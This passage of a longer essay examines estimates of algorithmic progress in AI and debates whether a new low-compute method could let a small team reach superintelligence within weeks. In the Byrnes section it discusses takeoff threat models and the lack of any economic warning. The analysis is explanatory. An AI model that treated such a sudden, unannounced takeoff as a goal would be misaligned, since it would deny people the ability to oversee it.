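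This estimate comes from past records, not experiments. The models with the newest methods usually also had the most compute, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other when fitting a statistical model. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might shrink the estimate by about a factor of ten.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, based mostly at MIT, tried to reconstruct the figure by measuring the contributions of individual improvements. In experiments called ablations, they replaced components of a small modern transformer, one at a time, with the versions researchers had used years earlier, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach the same loss. The components included the optimizer, which sets how far to adjust each parameter during training, and the normalization,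 which keeps the numbers passing through the network within a manageable range.

Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and some barely improved it. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the transformer's, gives 21.7, but a network with all of the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline, an LSTM. LSTMs were the leading networks for text before the transformer. They read one word at a time and keep a running memory of what they have read.

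For what it didn't test, the team used other researchers' estimates: about twofold for mixture-of-experts networks (which use only part of the network for each token), 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and at most threefold for better data. Multiplied together with the gains the team measured, these come to about 76-fold, which left a further factor of 290 to explain.

### A gain that grows with the machine

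The ablations used small training runs, whereas the 22,000-fold figure describes progress up to the large runs of 2023. So the team trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes, from under two million parameters to between twenty and thirty million, and plotted loss against compute. The transformer's lead widened as the networks grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one fairly high level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

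An improvement like this is scale-dependent, meaning that its efficiency gain grows as developers use more compute. The gain can grow even if nobody improves the method any further, and a short derivation shows why. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would make some errors. What matters is the loss above that floor. Suppose it falls with compute *C* as follows, with *b* larger than *a*:

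*old method: L = C^(−a)*

*new method: L = C^(−b)*

Both formulas give a loss of 1 when *C* is 1, so *C* here counts compute in multiples of the amount at which the two methods do equally well. If the new method uses *C*, the old method needs some larger amount, *C′*, to match it:

*(C′)^(−a) = C^(−b)*, and therefore *C′ = C^(b/a)*

The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts:

*C′/C = C^(b/a − 1)*

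If *a* and *b* are equal, the exponent is zero and extra compute doesn't widen the gap, though one method can still be better than the other by a fixed factor. Most of the small refinements behaved roughly this way.

Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a 2017-style transformer. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore grows with compute *C* as *C^0.33*, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the gain nearly ten times as large. The fitted curves meet at about 3 × 10^12 FLOP, which the graphics cards used to train AlexNet could perform in three seconds. Nobody trains a language model with so little compute, but the meeting point sets the scale for the table.

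| Compute used by the transformer (FLOP) | Compute an LSTM would need (FLOP) | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^17 | 14 |
| 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 130 |
| 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1,300 |

The refinements that came after 2017 raise the transformer's exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, so they add something close to a fixed factor.

The team's own total is a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute levels. The move from the LSTM to the early transformer accounts for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against the amount of text accounts for another factor of 3.7. Both changes help more in larger runs. All other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of the total. The 2024 estimate is still 6.5 times higher, and better data or many small uncounted improvements might explain the difference.

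These totals depend on extending the curves about a hundred-thousandfold in compute beyond the largest test networks, which took roughly 10^17 FLOP to train. Over that range, a small error in the slope changes the total a great deal. If the difference between the exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed to a measured loss at the small end. Some of the gap between transformers and LSTMs may also exist because researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the total in every version of the calculation the team tried. At 2017 compute levels, the curves give a gain of about 77-fold for the transformer, reasonably close to the 60-fold in the 2024 estimate.

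"Progress in ideas" is hard to define when the benefit of a method depends on scale. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. If a developer kept training a 2017 transformer with compute growing at that rate, its advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 60 percent a year, even without any new inventions. Its advantage over another transformer would not grow at all. Some of the progress that the 2024 estimate attributed to a steady stream of new methods may therefore have come from running one method on bigger machines.

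It also matters for the small team in the early story. By the estimate of Gundlach and colleagues, a developer limited to 10^16 FLOP may have gained only about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would deliver over ten years. Such a developer might not even have recognized the best ideas, because a method that pays off on a large machine can look mediocre, or even harmful, on a small one. (Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of method that needs little compute, has also drawn on this evidence.)

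### Better text

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their networks on the same text, so their experiments couldn't measure the gains from better text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, varied both the text and the method. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of text, then trained small models using combinations of the two.

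The recipes ran from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, held about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole Internet, and a trained classifier picks the pages most likely to improve a model.

Patel and Han scored their models on ten sets of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple-choice. Loss wouldn't have been a fair measure because it depends on the text a model has to predict. In runs of 10^19 FLOP, about as much as the first transformer used, the better text had the same effect as 12.0 times as much compute, and the better recipe had that of 3.7 times as much. The two effects were mostly independent. If they multiply, together they equal a 44-fold increase in compute over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

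This seems to conflict with the finding that one design change supplied most of the gain, largely because of the starting year. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so by 2019 the largest design change had already happened and only refinements were left to measure. Gundlach and colleagues also found those refinements to be small.

The tests could explain some of the rest. Multiple-choice questions may favor models trained on textbook-like text, and a classifier that selects for good test results will tend to choose such text.

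Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models mattered little, because much of it made large training runs possible. As networks and clusters of chips grow, training becomes unstable, memory runs out, and runs can become too slow to finish. Methods that prevent these problems may save no compute in a run of 10^19 FLOP, where the problems hardly arise.

They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones can absorb a lot of it and still learn from the good. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, which gives worse results than using a bigger, lower-quality collection. They didn't test AI-written text, which companies now use widely. If it turns out to be a poor substitute, progress from better data could run out,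 because filtering a fixed Internet can only help so much.

### Sixfold a year, or sixtyfold

All these experiments concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that succeeds. Since late 2024 they have used it heavily to make reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

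Test scores reflect both stages. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, to place the models on a single scale of capability. To work out how much of the improvement came from compute alone, they looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The models within a generation differ in size but share the same methods and data, so differences in their scores show the effect of extra compute.

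On average, multiplying compute by *e*, about 2.72, raised the score by 0.168 points. Among the leading models, better methods and data added 0.297 points a year on top of the effect of compute. One year of these improvements was therefore worth 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, such multiplications:

*e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6*

The compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year. The leading models improved by 0.55 points a year overall, so methods and data together supplied slightly more than half of the improvement. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a higher guess for the share from methods, perhaps 60 or 80 percent.

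The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The LLaMA 2 models alone give about fourfold and the LLaMA 3.1 models about twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to 50-fold. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the LLaMA 3.1 models were so different. They also had too little data to test whether the gain depends on scale, and assumed that it doesn't, which is doubtful given the LSTM experiments.

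Catching up with an existing capability seems to be even faster. One analyst looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and measured, for each level of test score, the yearly fall in the smallest amount of training compute that had reached it. The median fall was 16-fold per year, and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, and a critic said this spread made the method unreliable. The analyst defended only the rough size of the result, and expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

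It makes sense that matching an existing model takes less compute than being first to reach its level. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can often find out how the leader reached it. It can also train a small model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, and the compute that produced those answers isn't counted in the small model's total. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Some of the apparent gain may not be real, because developers of newer models have had more time to tune them to popular tests, and the test questions are more likely to have leaked into those models' training text.

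### What the companies disclosed in 2026

Outside researchers have to guess how much compute the leading companies use. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP.

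That is less than five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from GPT-4's level, a leading model in 2026 would have used about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so the company hadn't just moved the computation to a later stage of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more.

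Anthropic still spends heavily on compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Leading AI chips rent for around $3 an hour each. If they run at 40 percent of their top speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million, or 2 percent of that quarter's spending. Much of the rest presumably goes to serving customers, but companies also need compute to try out new methods, and Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Finding the better methods that made the final runs so small may have taken a great deal of compute.

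Kaplan's figures also show how much progress the pretraining experiments miss. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Pretraining loss alone would therefore show almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Anthropic tested the models under differing conditions, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

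Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. According to a separate estimate from 2025, the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as ten times more pretraining compute, although the models cost more to run.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) looked at figures that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models, all tested on the company's own code. Since early 2026, the loss had been falling about seven times as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025. According to Radar Digital, measures of capability didn't speed up to match, and researchers disagree about the reason. A single figure for "algorithmic progress" would hide both this episode and the earlier one, when capability rose for a time with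 hardly any change in loss.

### Why the estimates differ

The table converts the estimates to yearly rates. Its last column shows how long it would take at each rate for the compute needed for a given capability to fall from 10^26 FLOP to 10^22. One Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, could do 10^22 FLOP in about ten months at 40 percent of its top speed.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Years from 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
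|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 estimate | Pretraining, from published results, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, mainly changes of design, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 12 |
| Patel and Han | Pretraining at 10^19 FLOP, recipes and text, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 14 |
| Ho and colleagues | Test scores of leading models, all stages of training | 6 | 5 |
| Catching up | Least compute that reaches a given score, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | 2 to 3 |

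The rates differ partly because they measure different things. The three lowest exclude reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the recent gain. Gundlach and colleagues also exclude improvements in training text, while Patel and Han include them but start measuring after the transformer was introduced. The highest rate includes everything a follower can borrow from the leader as part of the follower's progress.

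The estimated gain from better methods also depends on the amount of compute at which they are compared with the old ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025, and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better methods in 2026. If the old methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model, the gain is a little over threefold. If the company instead used the new methods with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the old methods might need only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson argues that the lower figure is the right one for judging whether runaway AI progress is possible on a fixed stock of chips.

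For the same reason, the last column of the table is not a forecast. It is calculated as if methods worked as well at 10^22 FLOP as they do at 10^26. Scale-dependent methods work less well in smaller runs, so some of the efficiency gains that developers see in large runs would disappear.

### GPT-2 for $73

Andrej Karpathy's nanochat, an open project for training small language models cheaply, shows how such gains have reduced the cost of matching GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, for about $43,000. In early 2026 Karpathy matched its average performance on 22 tests with three hours of training on eight Nvidia H100 chips, for $73.

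The cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 had fallen almost 600-fold. The price of an hour on one chip had dropped from $8 to $3, and by the makers' figures the newer chip is about eight times as fast. That leaves a factor of roughly 27 for better methods, better training text and fuller use of the chips. With the knowledge of 2026, OpenAI could have trained such a model on its 2019 chips in about six hours, so that hardware was far more than sufficient, though nobody could have known it at the time.

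This supports Yudkowsky's 2006 point that how powerful a computer AI needs depends on how well people understand the problem. However, the cheap version came seven years after the expensive one. Karpathy relied on what other researchers had learned from training much larger models, and on text they had filtered with the help of a much larger model. An ordinary 2008 desktop, at 10^11 FLOP per second, might still need more than a decade to repeat the $73 run, and the resulting model would write fluent paragraphs but often drift off topic.

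### Insight and content

The measurements favor Yudkowsky on the number of important ideas. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer alone supplied 72 percent of the efficiency gain they could account for, measured in powers of ten, while many refinements together supplied very little. They describe long stretches of small improvements and rare design changes that matter much more. Reinforcement learning for reasoning looks like another general method with a large effect. This pattern is closer to Yudkowsky's guess of about ten insights, one or two of them important, than to Hanson's thousands of small ones.

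The early view also requires the insight to work on ordinary machines, and the evidence for that is much weaker. After the 2023 scoring of the debate, some readers imagined sending the transformer paper back to 2008. A desktop of that year could have done 10^16 FLOP in about a day, and at that scale the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is a factor of 14. Reaching the factor of 1,300 would have taken 10^22 FLOP, or nearly four months on the world's fastest supercomputer.

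Hanson's best evidence is the 12-fold gain from text. Over six years, better content improved small models more than better recipes did. But developers got this gain by choosing among pages that people had already written. They often used a classifier to choose, and a classifier is a fairly simple program, so some of the credit should go to methods. The gains from reinforcement learning also fit his view poorly, since a model that practices on problems produces much of its own experience, as AlphaGo Zero did.

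Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether ideas or hardware mattered more, and neither foresaw that the most valuable idea of the period would help a hundred times as much on a large machine as on a small one. A capability first appears on hardware that only a few companies can afford, and within several years others can reproduce it for a tiny fraction of the cost. Neither man described this sequence, but it makes a lead harder to keep, as Hanson expected. It also lets small teams reproduce old capabilities, though only after the large companies have moved on to something better.

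## The present case for a new method that needs little compute

Nearly every measurement of AI progress since 2012 concerns neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, thinks these networks are the wrong kind of program for AGI. If he is right, the compute they need is a poor guide to what AGI will need. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes 2025), he defends something close to the old scenario, in which a small group finds a new kind of AI, trains it on cheap hardware, and reaches superintelligence with almost no warning. He expects the new method in 5 to 25 years. He guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance instead expect language models to develop continuously into superintelligence.

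### From the cortex to superintelligence

The argument begins with the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes thinks the whole cortex runs more or less one learning method, which starts from random connections and acquires vision, language and everything else through experience. The method can't be very complicated, because the instructions for building the entire brain fit in the genome. It is also extremely general, since people whose brains had evolved on the African savannah later invented farming, computers and rockets. So a fairly simple method of general learning exists. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do, but nobody has turned one into a useful program.

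Some readers doubted that this method would be so different from what engineers already have. One quoted the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's claim that current models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Another, who had modeled a different part of the brain, thought the cortex and the transformer do much the same job, and that language models mainly lack the regions beneath the cortex. If so, AGI might be a language model with some additions, and the companies that own the best language models would probably build it. The cortex shows that a program could learn from one person's experience, but it is weaker evidence that the program would be unlike a transformer.

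Byrnes puts language models in a different class mainly because they learn by imitation. A model trained on examples of people responding to a situation in a certain way will start responding that way too, whereas a person who hears something baffling is more likely to try to work it out. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, as deaf children did in Nicaragua, and Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on text without grammar would do the same. In his view, imitation produces useful abilities quickly but can't take a model much beyond what people already know. He predicts that language models will never pass his test of AGI, which is to found a company and build it up to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

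Byrnes guesses that, with the new method, about one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch and then run it at human speed. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what companies used for language models in 2022.

The method would also need little further research. Once it does something impressive that language models can't, Byrnes expects reaching superintelligence to take 0 to 30 person-years of work (a person-year is one person working for a year). He reads *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, as involving millions of person-years over the same interval. He reasons that a system without human answers to copy has to work its way up to human understanding, and that whatever might stop it short of superintelligence would probably have stopped it earlier. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero,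 which was easy to take far beyond the level of a skilled player after the hard work of getting it there. The developers could also give the system more neurons, run it faster, or make copies that share what they learn.

Byrnes concludes from this that AI will go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run would pass both points in the same week. The developers wouldn't need income or investors to pay for computers, so they would probably keep improving the system instead of selling it, which would leave the world with no economic warning.

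Recursive self-improvement matters much less to Byrnes's argument than to Yudkowsky's in 2008, which needed it to explain why progress would speed up so much. In terms of Bostrom's ratio, Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be so low after the discovery that an ordinary research effort is enough for rapid progress. Self-improvement might shorten the last stretch, but he asks whether it would "even matter" by that point, since an AI good enough at AI research to improve itself would already be good at everything else.

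The AI imagined in 2008 was a mind that programmers would largely design, whereas Byrnes's program starts out knowing nothing. He can accept Hanson's claim that a capable mind holds a great deal of knowledge, because he thinks the right program could gather it with little compute. The superintelligence he imagines might never have heard of cryptocurrency, but after a day of reading and experimenting it would understand the subject better than any human expert.

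This version avoids the trouble Yudkowsky had with growth equations because it doesn't depend on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. But it relies heavily on Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, which isn't based on any measurement.

### Crude versions first

Christiano's objection to Yudkowsky, that somebody would have found such a powerful method by now if it existed, applies here too. Byrnes concedes that very profitable inventions seldom sit undiscovered for years, but he gives a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproved despite a $1 million prize. A proof can be hard to find and still look elegant afterward, so a long search doesn't mean the answer is complicated.

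Another objection is that language models will reach superintelligence first. Byrnes replies that they won't, "not soon, not ever". The rest of his forecast depends on this claim, but he says he won't argue for it in the post.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, made the most detailed objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a new method might appear but, like Christiano, expects somebody to build a crude version first. That version might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses to learn, and it would improve over years. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a large cluster would have trained a system that could do much of AI research. Greenblatt adds that a thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, even though it took many years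 to develop.

Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with board games. Chess and Go programs took years to pass through the human range. He estimated from AlphaGo Zero's training record that going from a skilled human to a strongly superhuman level would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. That increase would be a minor obstacle if Byrnes is right about the starting point, because 300 graphics cards is still a small cluster. It would be a larger one if Greenblatt is right that the early versions will be a thousand times less efficient.

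Byrnes answers that a crude version wouldn't be impressive, because a system missing an essential part can't do anything that language models can't already do, and hardly anybody notices it. One commenter replied that evolution works in small steps, so each part of the brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. There might be twenty such parts, each hard to discover, and the genome has plenty of room for them. Another commenter pointed out that engineers may find the parts in a different order than evolution did. For example, if they copy a steam engine piece by piece, it may not run until they add the last piece.

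The gap is small partly because Byrnes starts counting when the new method surpasses language models at something important. The better language models get, the later that moment comes. Researchers could spend twenty years gradually improving the method before then, and the takeoff could still look sudden to outsiders, though rivals who had followed the research might be only a few months behind.

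Greenblatt also expects developers to combine an early version of the new method with imitation of human text, which would make it useful sooner and the change more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with the new method. He imagines a device in Alice's brain that makes her repeat whatever Bob says, and expects she would learn less with it. Greenblatt replies that developers don't have to use the text so clumsily. They only need to find some way to benefit from it, and he is probably right that they would try.

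Greenblatt put the chance of the extreme scenario at about 3 percent. In it, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10 percent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there would be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the jump would be and who would make it, since a large jump could also happen inside a large company.

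### Did language models quickly approach a ceiling?

In February 2026 Byrnes returned to the question of how long a new method stays crude. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes 2026) compares two views of machine learning. On one view, researchers soon get close to the best results that a given method, data and hardware allow. On the other, a long series of small improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find, eventually makes the method many times more efficient.

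Byrnes thinks language models fit the first view better. Drawing largely on work by Gundlach and colleagues, he says improvements to the learning method since the transformer have probably added less than a factor of ten, or about 30 percent a year. Engineers also work constantly to keep new chips busy, but the gains are limited because no chip can be more than 100 percent busy. Much of the remaining progress came from better data, and he expects the new kind of AI to depend far less on it.

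Byrnes first put the factor at three to five, then raised it to ten within days, after commenters listed techniques that the experiments had left out. One was an optimizer called Muon, which may double efficiency by itself, and small experiments may have missed others. Byrnes also leaves reinforcement learning out of the total because he finds it hard to express as an efficiency gain. This makes the ceiling look closer than it is, since reinforcement learning has allowed small models to solve problems that much larger ones couldn't solve without it.

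Christiano believed in a gradual takeoff, but he made an early version of this argument in 2018. He wrote that twenty good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly get close to the leading results of 2017 in three years if they had the later hardware, data and software tools. That is 60 person-years, only twice the upper end of Byrnes's range for his final stretch.

If early versions of the new method are ten times less efficient than later ones, a small team can buy ten cards instead of one. If they are a thousand times less efficient, as Greenblatt suggested, the team probably can't afford to train them. The history of language models gives some support to the smaller number, but it is only one example. Byrnes himself doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence either way.

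### The compute in a childhood

The claim about one graphics card goes back to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes 2023). Byrnes gave a 75 percent chance that an Nvidia RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, could run an AI as able as John von Neumann at human speed. His estimate was for a mature program, three years after the basic method became widely known. The 2025 forecast goes further because it also covers training and assumes that developers will find most of the savings before the system looks impressive.

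The estimate starts with the number of signals that cross synapses in the brain each second, which Byrnes puts at 10^13 to 10^14. If each signal counts as one FLOP, the brain does at most about 10^14 FLOP per second. A person needs about twenty years, or 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, to become a competent engineer:

*10^14 FLOP per second × 6.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP*

This is about a three-hundredth of the estimate for GPT-4, and less than GPT-3 used in 2020. Companies have therefore had enough computing power for years to do a run of this size, and if the calculation is right, they lacked the method.

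But both inputs are uncertain. Byrnes started from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who allowed for 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Byrnes also thinks a well-written program might need a hundred times less computation than a simulation of neurons. The table shows what these rates imply for twenty years of learning, using Byrnes's figure of 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second for the gaming card and assuming that the H100s run at 40 percent of their top speed.

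| Brain's rate (FLOP per second) | Twenty years of learning (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 4090 | Time on ten H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 6 × 10^20 | 3 months | 2 days |
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 2.4 years | 18 days |
| 10^14 | 6 × 10^22 | 24 years | 6 months |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 240 years | 5 years |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 24,000 years | 500 years |

At 10^14, the gaming card is about as fast as a brain, so training on it would take about as long as a human childhood. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that training on one card might take many months, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Those times fit the first two rows much better than the third. He gets these times by assuming that training would go more than a hundred times faster than a childhood, partly because many copies could learn in parallel. Parallel learning shortens training without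 reducing the total computation, so the savings in computation would have to come from a more efficient program or from skipping parts of childhood that teach nothing useful.

There is some reason to expect that a new method would need much less compute than a detailed simulation of the brain. In an update to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes describes programs that imitate the Super Nintendo games console. One that copied the console's behavior almost perfectly needed a processor of about 3 GHz. In the 1990s, cruder ones ran the same games on 25 MHz processors, which had less than a hundredth of that clock speed. Similarly, an AI program could leave out much of what neurons do. Nobody knows how much it could leave out, because the method hasn't been discovered.

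Memory may be a worse problem than arithmetic. A comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that graphics cards reach their top speed only when they multiply large, full tables of numbers, while activity in the brain is sparse and scattered. The RTX 4090 can fetch about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory. If it had to fetch one byte for each of 10^14 signals a second, it would be a hundred times too slow. For reasons like these, Jacob Cannell, a researcher who read a draft of the post, thought training would take about 1,000 graphics cards.

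Byrnes answered that the brain's hundred trillion synapses store much less information than their number suggests, perhaps 10 gigabytes. The card could read that much a hundred times a second. In 2024 he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The card could read 100 gigabytes only ten times a second, and its own memory holds 24 gigabytes, but Byrnes kept his original estimate. Most hobbyists couldn't afford a thousand cards, though a well-funded startup could.

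The calculation also leaves out the compute used to search for the method. A team that had a thousand failed runs of 6 × 10^22 FLOP before one succeeded would use three times the compute of GPT-4's training. Some readers argued that evolution did a similar search over millions of lifetimes, so the total compute needed lies somewhere between that of one childhood and that of all of evolution. Byrnes thinks a few programmers could find the necessary details by trial and error, because the genome has so little room for them.

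If Byrnes's estimate is roughly right, creating a mind takes only about twenty times as much compute as running it for a year. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, had suggested a ratio of several hundred million by extrapolating from language models. The lower ratio revives the earlier worry about a hardware overhang. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs by the time anyone can create one.

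### What the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows

Byrnes also predicted in 2025 that language models would remain research tools, like search engines and programming software. He thought people would find the new method with only ordinary help from language models. Eighteen months later, AI solved the problem he had used to show how long an answer can go undiscovered.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day. Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that a proof would probably require "a new type of mathematics" or an unexpected connection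 between two fields. He had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge, besides posing the question, steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. It also reports that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Earlier in the year, Claude had raised the share of the zeta function's zeros proven to lie where Riemann predicted, from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic said then that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

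The proof supports one of Byrnes's points, that a long search can fail even when there is something to find. Able people had looked for a proof for 167 years, with a large prize on offer for part of that time. But the proof also counts against his claim that language models will only help with the search for a new kind of AI, because a model that can supply a crucial step in mathematics might also supply one in the theory of learning.

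It is less clear that the proof contains an insight in the sense of a general idea that can be stated briefly. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Williams writes that it is too early to tell whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere. If they find a short argument in it, that will be strong evidence that AI can produce the kind of insight the early writers had in mind. If the proof stays enormous, AI may have succeeded by combining a vast number of known results, which is closer to Hanson's view.

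Mathematics also has an advantage over AI research because Lean can immediately confirm that a step is valid. Yudkowsky thinks this difference is small. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* as saying that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. Byrnes's own estimate that a training run needs only ten chips for two weeks strengthens this reply, because a company with 100,000 chips could then test 10,000 candidate methods at once and have language models propose the next batch. However, Byrnes believes that a nearly correct method may score no better than a useless one, so the tests might give little guidance.

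Byrnes discussed AI mathematics a few months before the proof. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes 2026), he argues that reinforcement learning makes small but valuable changes to abilities that come mostly from human text. In the discussion below the post, he says that mathematicians can usually understand an AI's result with the concepts they already have. He contrasts this with the two centuries people spent building number theory from almost nothing. He still believes there is a kind of "figuring things out" that language models will never manage, but admits he finds it hard to turn this belief into definite predictions.

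That makes the belief difficult to test, though the Riemann proof could provide one test. If mathematicians need years of study and new concepts to understand it, the comparison with learning a name will no longer fit. Either way, if an AI supplies the missing idea, the idea could still be small and the takeoff sudden, but the project would probably be at a large company rather than in a basement. A few large companies own the best models and have the most chips for testing what the models suggest.

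### Others who expect a new idea

People who think new ideas now matter more than scale disagree widely about how much hardware human-level AI would take. Yudkowsky's estimate is lower than Byrnes's. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes an exchange in which Yudkowsky roughly stands by his 2008 guess that a 1990s home computer would be enough, but says people might need a hundred or a thousand years to find the program. He says a superintelligence could probably do it on a 286, a chip from 1982. One reader objected that the 286 was too slow to perform even a few operations on every pixel of a video.

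Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's developers, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. He thought researchers could test a new idea without the world's largest computers, and cited as examples AlexNet and the original transformer paper, in which no experiment used more than 64 graphics cards. He still expected the new age of research to have big computers.

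Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, shares Byrnes's complaint that language models imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions. But his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that, during seventy years of AI research, general methods that could use increasing computation beat methods that relied on human knowledge. On that view, a new idea would be valuable because it made good use of very large computers.

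People can hold low hardware estimates without believing in sudden takeoff. Christiano, for example, said in 2018 that superhuman chess takes a much smaller brain than an insect's, and that a mind no smarter than a crow might conceivably outdo people at science if somebody designed it for that.

### Rules that count chips

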